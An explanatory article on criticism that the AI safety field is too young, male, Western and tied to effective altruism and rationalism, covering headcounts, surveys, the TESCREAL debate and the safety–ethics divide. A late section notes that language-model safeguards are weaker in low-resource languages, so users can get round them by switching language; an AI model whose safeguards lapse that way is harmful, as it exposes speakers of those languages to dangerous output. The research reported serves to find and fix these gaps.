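# Criticism of the AI safety field as demographically and geographically narrow

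## Who works in AI safety, and where?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm, but the name usually refers to the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, up to and including human extinction. Some do technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, while others work on policy or run campaigns. Critics, many of them inside the field, say that this group is too young, too male, too concentrated in San Francisco, Berkeley and London, and too dependent on two small intellectual movements. The group's makeup is a separate matter from its beliefs, and neither determines whether its claims are right. Counts of the people in the field can only show its makeup, and the counts made so far are poor.

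One of the two movements is effective altruism (EA), which uses evidence and calculation to choose how to do the most good. Global health and poverty dominated the early surveys of its members, according to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* by Rethink Priorities, the research group that runs the surveys. Much of the movement later turned towards AI, partly through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, an existential risk (one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects) outweighs almost anything else. Many effective altruists came to see advanced AI as the biggest such risk, and donors from the movement were early major funders of AI safety.

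The rationalist community grew up around the internet forum LessWrong and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a machine much smarter than people could escape human control. The community is centred in Berkeley and overlaps heavily with effective altruism, though many people who work on AI safety belong to neither. AI ethics is a separate tradition of research and advocacy on the harms of systems already in use, such as bias, surveillance and the exploitation of labour.

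Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, have described how the circles around effective altruism and LessWrong turned into the field of AI safety. They treat these circles as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, and trace it through its forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

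Forums and career advice bring people into the field. Ahmed and colleagues picture a computer science student at an American university who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on machines more intelligent than people), follows the online debates and chooses a career to match. The student ends up at a company that builds language models and still reads the community's papers after work. Forecasts add urgency, because someone who believes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people) may be ten years away has reason to drop other plans. Research papers turn the concern into specific problems that newcomers can work on. Prizes pay outsiders to try those problems, but the sponsor sets the question and chooses the judges, so entrants benefit from learning the community's vocabulary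 first.

Members then take jobs across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and bring their ideas with them. Transformer's essay *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its flaws. This explains how a small group could keep recruiting people like itself, but it would take headcounts and surveys to show how many of today's researchers came in by this route.

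### How many people, and in which places

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on an online forum for effective altruists. It estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance or advocacy. Its author's estimate for 2022 was 400. The author used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated the staff of each one.

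That count covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, as a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out in a comment on the post. It leaves out university scientists who work on safety under another label, as well as many Chinese groups. The commenter's own centre had about 18 technical staff, but the list showed 10. The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but somebody who works there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them do relevant work. The true total could easily be several hundred higher.

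The list has no column for location, but head offices are easy to establish, and even a rough tally is informative. Ten technical employers have 18 or more people each, which makes 287 of the 645 in the table. Six of the ten have their head office in the San Francisco Bay Area: Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, MATS, Constellation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 158 people between them. The UK government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research have theirs in London, with 99. Only Apart Research, which works largely online, falls outside the two cities' orbit. (The tally credits everyone to head office, which is wrong at least for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since both have staff on each side of the Atlantic.)

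Policy work is more concentrated in Europe. The European AI Office in Brussels is the largest employer, with 50 people. The next three are all in England: the Centre for the Governance of AI has 40, and the AI Security Institute's governance staff and the Leverhulme Centre have 25 each. The largest employers on the technical and policy lists are both government bodies, and neither existed before 2023. The field is no longer a private project of Californian donors, although the civil servants may come from the same circles as everyone else in it.

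Five entries across the two tables are Chinese, with 45 people between them, or about 4% of the total. No entry has a name that places it in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Some of that gap is probably due to how the author searched.

Better data exist on where effective altruists live. Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024* that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom and another 32% elsewhere in Europe. London had 6.7% of respondents and the Bay Area 5.7%, so most members live outside the two places where the movement is popularly thought to be concentrated. The most engaged members are more concentrated in hubs. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the top tier of engagement, as did 49% in London, both far above the average. Low- and middle-income countries, where more than four-fifths of humanity lives, accounted for about 7% of the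 sample, and roughly half of those respondents came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

### Gender, age and ethnicity

The main source on who does the research is now more than two years old. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a software company with an interest in AI alignment (the branch of safety work that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that most were under 30 and that 84% were male, with approximately nine men to every woman. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and four people were conservatives. Only about 40% had been involved for two years or more, yet 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

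The two gender figures, 84% men and nine men to one woman, can both be correct if some respondents were counted as neither. Otherwise, the ratio would mean 90% men. In a sample of 125, 84% is 105 men, and a ninth of that is about 12 women. The remaining eight or so people, about 7% of the sample, may have been non-binary, preferred another description or skipped the question. Berg and colleagues do not break that group down. A dozen women is also a small sample for drawing conclusions about what women in the field think.

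Sampling is the bigger problem. AE Studio recruited virtually everyone through a post on LessWrong and rewarded participation with a $40 donation to AI safety organisations. Both choices favour people who are already in rationalist and EA circles and like those charities. A professor who publishes on robust machine learning and never opens LessWrong had almost no chance of appearing. The employers that respondents chose to name included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute, which have two of the largest technical teams in the 2025 headcount. The survey is therefore decent evidence about the young, online part of the field in early 2024, but it can't show how much of the field that part makes up, because the recruitment method favoured it.

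The EA Survey is newer and much larger, but it covers the effective altruism movement, many of whose members do not work on AI. Of its 2,078 respondents in 2024, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women. Three-quarters described themselves as white, and the median age was 31, up from 25 a decade earlier. This sample is also self-selected, but the gap between it and the AE Studio survey suggests that alignment research is considerably more male than the movement it recruits from. If so, effective altruism alone does not explain the imbalance, and the technical background that most research jobs require probably contributes to it.

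There is no census of AI safety workers. There are no published figures for the ethnic makeup or age structure of the field as a whole, or for the nationalities of the 1,100 people in the headcount, and there is no data at all on the class or income of the families they come from. Statements such as "AI safety is mostly white" may well be true, but they rest on the EA Survey or on personal impression.

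### What is peculiar to AI safety

Technology is a mostly male industry, so AI safety is best compared with AI as a whole. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reported LinkedIn data showing that women were 26% of people hired into AI roles in the United States in 2025, compared with half of new hires elsewhere. Women were 18% of those hired as "member of technical staff", the usual title for researchers and engineers at AI laboratories, and Fortune (2026), using the same data, put their share of "head of AI" jobs at 20%. Their share of the existing workforce is higher, at 34.3% of US AI professionals on LinkedIn, according to a compilation by WomenTech Network, an organisation for women in technology. Among researchers, the imbalance used to be greater. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers in which 91% of respondents were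 men. Men were also 89% of those who did not reply, so the imbalance was not due to who answered.

| Group | Year | Share of men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers, via LessWrong | 2024 | 84% | Berg and colleagues |
| EA Survey respondents | 2024 | about two-thirds | Elsey and Moss |
| Machine learning researchers | 2019 | 91% | *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| New US hires, "member of technical staff" | 2025 | 82% | Axios |
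| New US hires, all AI roles | 2025 | 74% | Axios |
| US AI professionals on LinkedIn | 2025 | about 66% | WomenTech Network |

The share of men in alignment research is similar to that in other technical areas of AI. The share of women is lower, at roughly 9% compared with 18% of technical staff hires, because AE Studio's figures apparently include a third gender category and LinkedIn's do not. AE Studio's sample was self-selected and included only a dozen women, so the difference is too unreliable to support a conclusion. AI safety probably inherited most of its gender imbalance from the wider AI profession.

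Ethnicity shows a similar pattern, at least in the United States. When the Pew Research Center surveyed AI experts, too few Black and Hispanic experts responded for Pew to report their views separately. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Appendix B*, attribute this to the makeup of the AI field in general.

AI safety differs from the rest of AI research in its geography. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey of AI, credits China with 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, Europe with 11.1%, India with 7.6% and the United States with 7.3%. These shares are minimums, because the country is unknown for 39% of publications. Of the 100 most-cited papers that year, 46 had an author at an American institution and 41 had one at a Chinese institution. Sub-Saharan Africa produced under 1% of publications and Latin America and the Caribbean 1.2%. Since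 Africa and Latin America are nearly missing from AI research as a whole, their absence from AI safety is no surprise. The safety field differs in how small a place China and India have in it. Even if the 2025 headcount missed most Chinese groups and the real number is four times as high, China's share of the safety field would still be smaller than its share of AI research.

The field is also small. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, drew more than 26,000 people in 2025, over twenty times the estimated size of the entire AI safety workforce. People in AI safety also differ from other AI researchers in what worries them most. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that most worried them, and only 3% named existential risks, the worry on which AI safety was founded. Because the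 question allowed a single answer, the survey doesn't show how many others take such risks seriously as a second or third concern.

### A wider definition gives a different field

This section has so far used "AI safety" in its narrow sense. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simpler definition, under which a project counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That definition would also cover most of AI ethics, and they point out that people in the field often do not talk as if they accepted it.

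Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, surveyed research in the broadly defined field. They searched two large databases of scholarly papers, Web of Science and Scopus, for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed up the literature around 11 influential works. From some 2,800 candidates they kept 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest of the eight categories covers systems that fail when their data contains noise or outliers. Others cover attacks on neural networks, poor monitoring, and robots or software agents that do damage while they learn by trial and error. The papers on existential risk are in the smallest category.

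If these papers defined the field, its researchers would be very different people. They would be control engineers, computer vision researchers and software verification specialists, most of them with no tie to effective altruism or LessWrong. They would presumably be distributed across countries much as AI researchers in general are, with China among the leading countries. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that the narrow picture of the field does harm because it can shut out researchers who care about safety but do not share the concern with extinction.

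AE Studio found its respondents on LessWrong, whereas Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum, along with most papers that had not been peer reviewed. Much of the narrow field's writing appears in those sources. Their search also stopped on 1 November 2023. A search for "robust" will also include authors who don't think of themselves as working in AI safety. Counting them makes the field look broader, but it doesn't change who runs the training programmes or advises the AI companies, and the critics mostly have those people in mind. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh recorded the affiliations of the authors they reviewed, which could be used to map safety research in the wide sense by country. But they were studying risks and methods, and no one has yet published such a map.

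## Why do critics say the field cannot speak for humanity?

People in AI safety often describe their work as protecting humanity. Critics reply that a group so young, male and Western has no standing to speak for everyone else. This objection can be about legitimacy, meaning whether the group is entitled to shape decisions for others, or about trust, meaning whether others have confidence in it. A group can have either without the other. For example, a narrow field could earn wide trust through good work and still have no right to decide how much risk everyone else should bear.

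### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who researches algorithmic bias, is the best-known of these critics. She co-founded the network Black in AI and says Google fired her over her concerns about language models. In her 2022 Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she blamed effective altruism for steering AI research into a race to build harmful systems. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with the philosopher, historian and former longtermist Émile Torres, she recalled the founding of OpenAI and spoke of "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people".

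Gebru's complaint is also about power. She says longtermism suits billionaires because it doesn't require them to give their wealth to people alive today. Her example is Elon Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case in California. On the longtermist view, she argues, discrimination in his factory is a small matter compared with saving humanity.

Gebru and Torres set out the full argument in 2024 in the online journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and power. According to an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue gathered papers that had not found a publisher elsewhere, and the contributors reviewed one another's work. The reviewers probably shared the paper's general outlook, so their approval was a weaker test than usual.

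An engineer can test a system built for a known job, such as reading X-rays, against the demands of that job. AGI has no defined job, so Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests of what it should and should not do. This objection applies no matter who builds the system. Developers can partly answer it by testing for particular dangers, which doesn't require listing all the system's uses, but somebody has to choose those dangers. Silva and Oduro (2026) report in *Whose Safety?* that the leading companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for racial discrimination.

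Why, then, do companies pursue a goal that they cannot test for safety? Gebru and Torres answer with a set of overlapping movements that they call TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism aims to use technology to enhance human beings radically.
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, in the early 1990s.
- Singularitarianism expects a machine to improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
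- Cosmism, in its modern form, adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe.
- Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism complete the acronym.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the term "TESCREAL" because they kept having to list the same movements after the same people's names. Nick Bostrom, for instance, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement and helped found longtermism.

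Jaiswal (2025), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, describes Gebru and Torres's evidence as the writings of leading figures, press investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres count Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz among the billionaires who have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. This step of the argument depends on who the people are, though it concerns their beliefs and connections more than their sex or nationality. It is also hard to prove. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views, and Gebru says that the ideology fits the interests of large corporations very well. If a general-purpose product promises enormous profits, companies might be racing to build one even if nobody held these views.

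The paper then traces transhumanism back to eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers, the first wave of eugenicists, wanted to improve the population by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave followed once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism links the two waves because first-wave eugenicists developed it. Globaia, an educational organisation, says in its guide to the paper that the word dates to 1957, when Julian Huxley, a biologist and leading British eugenicist, took it up. This part of the argument concerns where the idea came from and does not depend on who works in the field today.

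The claim that discriminatory attitudes persist concerns living people most directly. Gebru and Torres quote offensive remarks by prominent figures and point to approving references to Charles Murray, the American political scientist known for his writing on race and IQ. They also trace the community's preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists. These examples show that such attitudes exist among influential members, but not how common they are, which would take a survey to establish. Just over half of the alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey called themselves progressive. That does not refute the charge, since progressives can be prejudiced too, but it is a reason to want better evidence than quotations.

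Gebru and Torres also accuse companies of using the word "safety" to escape responsibility. In the Truthdig conversation, Gebru described Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing output from ChatGPT, one of whom said he had lost his family because of five months of this work. Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders were warning about superintelligence. She said they asked the US Congress for regulation, then talked of leaving the European Union when it regulated them. This charge concerns conduct, so it could apply even to a company with a perfectly representative staff.

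Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for well-defined tasks. That recommendation rests mainly on the engineering argument, so a reader could accept it and reject everything they say about eugenics.

### Replies to it

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Galton also pioneered correlation and regression, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in algorithms. Likewise, whether an advanced AI could escape human control depends on how such systems behave, not on who first worried about it. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that they set out to explain why so many people treat AGI as an unquestioned goal. If the goal seems obvious only to a small group that inherited it, outsiders are entitled to ask for reasons, though they still have to judge those reasons on their merits.

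A second reply is that the bundle groups together people who want opposite things. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, Brennan compares Eliezer Yudkowsky with the investor Marc Andreessen. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely because he expects AI to kill everyone, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as the belief that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars, but likens this to the common ground a medieval peasant would notice between Republicans and Democrats. Brennan also says that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in transhumanism.

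Torres had already addressed this disagreement in the Truthdig conversation, saying that "doomers" and "accelerationists" imagine much the same future, with digital minds, immortality and space colonies, and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions. The label is therefore useful for asking whose idea of a good future dominates Silicon Valley, but it is a poor guide to AI policy because it groups people who want to build the technology with people who want to ban it. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on policy.

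Brennan also disputes that longtermist ethics explains the focus on AI. In Brennan's view, someone who expects AI to cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because longtermism affects how much weight a small probability of extinction should carry against harms that are certain. But Brennan is right that a person who thinks the probability is high needs no theory about future generations to worry about AI, since everyone now alive would be at risk. Most of the essay responds to Torres's articles, and it barely addresses the argument about testing.

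James Hughes, a longtime transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, attack the TESCREAL argument from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), they discussed their objections to the acronym and what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" might be. Their left-wing politics complicate the picture of transhumanism as the creed of libertarian billionaires.

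The dispute over the eugenics lineage is more about whether voluntary enhancement counts as eugenics than about the history. Early eugenicists persuaded governments to sterilise people by force, whereas most modern transhumanists want individuals to choose enhancements for themselves. Torres replies that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice.

Some of the people who now fear AI also came from outside the bundle, including, according to Gebru, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning. She attributes their change of mind to people around them, such as Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the physicist Max Tegmark, and compares the belief to a secular religion. She may be right about the influence, but if every scientist who becomes convinced counts as a recruit to the bundle, no scientist's agreement could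 count as evidence that the worry has merit.

Governments have since voiced the same fear. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The worry is no longer confined to one subculture, and an elected prime minister has a right to speak for British citizens that no research community has. But his statement is weak evidence that the worry is correct, because he may have got it from the field. Cremer and Kemp (2024) note in *Democratising Risk* that an earlier prime minister, Boris Johnson, had cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on existential risk, and that a think tank was passing advice from prominent scholars of the subject to the British government.

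### The argument from representation

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, researchers who have themselves worked on existential risk, make a narrower case than Gebru and Torres. They call the study of human extinction "commendable and overdue" but criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best world contains the greatest sum of well-being, so adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

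Few people hold all three views, and combining them has odd results. Under Bostrom's original definition, an existential catastrophe includes any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. That covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone next year and a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp suspect that most people would not put those two futures in the same category.

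They admit that their evidence on what people believe is thin. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither survey covers the general public or people who work on AI safety. They infer the field's views from its best-known books and papers, and say that individual authors differ in the details.

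They write that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but that relying on a single one is risky when so much is uncertain. They borrow the political theorist Hélène Landemore's definition of an elite as a group with decision-making power whose members would be unlikely to be chosen in a random draw from the population. By that standard, the field is an elite to the extent that its advice becomes policy. It needs a public mandate for proposals that governments adopt, though not for academic discussion.

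What counts as an existential risk also depends on values. Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and he suggests making the world safe first and then reflecting together on what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to our potential without first deciding what it is. They also point to Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes might require ubiquitous surveillance, which one person may see as a sensible precaution and another as a catastrophe in itself. They recommend separating the study of how humanity might die out from the ethics of which futures are worth having, and giving more people a say in which risks to accept.

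One objection to this critique is that every cause attracts the people who care about it most. Nobody demands that malaria researchers hold typical moral views, and everyone may gain if longtermists specialise in preventing extinction while others specialise in reducing poverty. This argument works for research and charity, but less well for proposals such as surveillance or a halt to AI development, which would bind people who never agreed to them. The critique also has less force against work concerned only with extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost everyone would want to avoid extinction, so a researcher working only to prevent it does not need the public to share a techno-utopian vision.

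Avoiding extinction is only one of the things people want from AI. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) reports a common charge from AI ethics that elites focus on extinction because it is the one AI harm that would also affect them. Silva and Oduro develop a version of this charge from the work of the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats well-off white men as if they were all of humanity. If she is right, people who set out to save "humanity" may have those men in mind.

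They tested the idea on 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using a language model to sort the titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers classed as AI safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The zero is less striking because only 246 of the safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups. If those 246 had named Black communities as often as comparable ethics papers did, about six would have done so. The remaining gap is partly due to the definitions, which usually class research on social bias as ethics.

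The most telling result, which does not depend on that sorting, is that researchers presented some failures of safety measures as problems of ethics. Several papers found that filters for toxic language, or the training used to align models, worked badly for speakers of African American English. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro read this as confirmation of Wynter's theory, but it could also reflect a division of labour between two fields. Because they coded only abstracts, they would also have missed any discussion of race in the body of a paper. Their sample is weak evidence about the movement that Gebru and Torres describe, since only 28 of the safety papers dealt with topics such as deception, control or dangerous capabilities.

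Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, wrote an editorial in Science titled "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argue that a technical agenda cannot answer questions about how to hold companies accountable or govern a technology that could transform society. They want a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the organisations and people around it and takes account of the values of many different groups. For example, a hospital's diagnostic tool might perform perfectly in the laboratory and still do harm if overworked staff have no time to question its results.

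Better recruitment alone would not fix this. A laboratory could hire a perfect cross-section of the world's population and still decide in private which risks to run. Lazar has also tried to bring the two research communities together, at a 2023 meeting described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). They seldom mix, partly because of the complaint that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI already harms.

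### Would a mass movement help?

In 2026 the debate over representation turned to political strategy. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is also a main funder of AI safety, ran an article arguing that the field needs a much broader base. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, replied that a mass movement could make the field lose its credibility as a source of expert advice, and that new supporters could bring their own concerns and push existential risk off the agenda.

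Leicht's first point is that officials may trust and listen to specialists because they do not look like campaigners. A mass movement would not settle the question of legitimacy either, because it would represent its own members rather than humanity, even if they far outnumbered today's researchers.

His second point gives the critics some support. If existential risk would lose its priority once more people had a vote on the agenda, then its current priority depends partly on who belongs to the movement. Either the newcomers or the present members could be wrong about the danger, and a vote would not settle which. But anyone who wants to keep the movement small for this reason has to explain why a small group should set priorities that a larger one would reject.

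## Does a narrow field choose the wrong problems?

Some critics set legitimacy aside, because even a field with a full public mandate could work on the wrong dangers. They argue that people who think alike make the same mistakes, so none of them notices the errors.

### How errors come to be shared

Suppose a company asks ten reviewers to check its method for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release, and each has a 30% chance of missing a flaw in it. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose they all learned the job from the same teacher and share a blind spot, so that either all of them see the flaw or none do. The chance that all ten miss it is then 30%, the same as for a single reviewer.

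Real groups fall somewhere in between, but even a small overlap in what reviewers miss causes most of the harm. If one flaw in ten lies where nobody in the group would think to look, the chance that everyone misses a flaw cannot fall below 10%, however many similar reviewers join. If ten like-minded reviewers all miss the same 30% of flaws, adding one person who also misses 30%, but independently of the others, lowers that chance from 30% to 9%. Even a less skilled outsider who misses 60% of flaws would lower it to 18%, while an eleventh insider would change nothing. This calculation leaves out the time spent answering outsiders' mistaken objections, and their good objections help only if insiders listen.

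None of this depends on anyone's age, sex or nationality. Ten British men trained in law, anthropology and nuclear engineering might be less likely to share a blind spot than ten people from ten countries who took the same course in AI safety. Critics who attribute the field's errors to its demographics therefore need separate evidence that people of different ages, sexes or nationalities choose different problems or notice different flaws.

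### Do different people choose different problems?

AE Studio's 2024 survey provides some evidence on gender. Berg and colleagues found that women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, slightly less likely to think that alignment researchers need a technical degree, and more likely to want other disciplines involved. But the sample held only about a dozen women, so one woman's answer moves the women's percentage by about eight points. The survey was also exploratory and asked many questions, so a few gaps could have appeared by chance.

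A larger sample comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with senior researchers. Among 719 applicants to its summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 programmes who gave their gender, men's interest exceeded women's by the most in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. Women were more interested than men in AI governance, where the gap in their favour was widest. They were also more interested in cooperative AI, which fits women's preference for coexistence in the smaller survey.

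Academic background could explain much of this. Men make up roughly 80% of people in software engineering and physics, while women make up about 60% in the humanities. Physicists may prefer to study how neural networks work internally, and humanities graduates may prefer governance, whatever their sex. Comparing men and women with the same degree would help to separate the effects of sex and background, but the MATS figures do not include such a comparison. If background is the cause, hiring more political scientists of either sex would change the research agenda far more than hiring more female physicists. Comparable figures do not seem to exist for nationality, ethnicity or class.

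The AE Studio survey also found more disagreement than its respondents expected. More than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, though they thought their colleagues would be lukewarm. Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they believed most of their colleagues did. People who defer to a consensus they have partly imagined can all make the same mistake, even if their private opinions vary. However, respondents accurately predicted one another's views on which research directions looked promising, and they generally doubted that current research covered the range of plausible approaches.

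### Safety and ethics as separate circles

The divide between AI safety and AI ethics is better documented. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on either subject, selected using keywords and a language model from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, compared with about 50% expected from random pairing.

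The 83.1% figure appears to leave out everyone who works on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller give separate rates of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and these combine to exactly 83.1% if the calculation ignores authors with mixed records. Authors with mixed records made up 51% of the network, which covered only people with at least two papers. A few keywords from the other field were enough to make a record mixed, but the figure still describes the more specialised half of the researchers.

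Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors accounted for 58% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the share was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

The study measures separation between disciplines and has no data on the authors' sex, ethnicity or nationality. It would count a team of Nigerian women who all worked on interpretability as another collaboration within safety.

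People who never write together may still work on related problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harm, and the safety papers with risks that more capable systems might bring. Researchers in both groups worried about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance. This overlap is more impressive because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took all the ethics papers from two specialist conferences and most of the safety papers from well-known safety groups and researchers, which should have exaggerated the divide.

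### Problems the field has neglected

Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly explain why no safety paper in their sample named Black communities. The 91 safety papers that evaluate models for harmful or untrustworthy output are a fairer test, because that category includes biased and unfair output. None of them made race a substantial topic. Ninety-one papers is a small sample, but the definition explains less of the absence of race here.

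Research methods may be part of the cause. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, while roughly 1% studied people and fewer than 1% drew on systems in use. Researchers who never study users will struggle to notice harm that affects some users more than others. Newcomers from any background could learn the same methods if they train in the same laboratories.

A more concrete example is the safety of models in "low-resource" languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safeguards are considerably weaker in these languages than in English, and that African languages have especially few safety tests. In one of the studies, a model answering in Hausa, a major West African language, presented toxic local products as safe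 for people. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that developers' corrections in English often fail to carry over to languages such as Hindi and Tamil.

Most of the tools for finding these failures are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. According to *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026), Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 publications on language model safety and found that languages other than English received minimal attention, even those with plenty of text, and that the gap was widening.

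A safeguard against dangerous misuse is weak if users can avoid it by switching languages. This is a failure by the field's own standards as well as its critics', because even someone who cares only about catastrophes has reason to fix it.

This research is also the best sign here that researchers' origins affect the problems they take up. The review of low-resource languages has twelve authors, seven of them at African institutions, and Banerjee and Mukherjee work at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur. Still, two papers cannot establish a pattern, and a shortage of data would hold back this work whoever did it. Lemofouet and colleagues blame, among other things, the uneven mix of languages in training data and a lack of feedback from native speakers. The lack of feedback does depend on who takes part.

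### Criticism from inside

Many people who share the field's main worry think it is too closed. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the field had made, among other questions. Eight called it too insular, four saw too little independent thought, and nine thought it relied too heavily on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. These counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The interviewer sought a variety of opinions rather than a representative sample, and could find nobody available from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which many interviewees criticised.

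Some of the experts named specific errors. Jamie Bernardi said that early writers had pictured an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get most of their ability from huge amounts of data. If so, many researchers prepared for the wrong kind of machine, perhaps because they had read the same books. Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical work, saying that no capable general-purpose models existed to experiment on. His argument is a good defence of doing theory, but it gives less support for being confident in the results.

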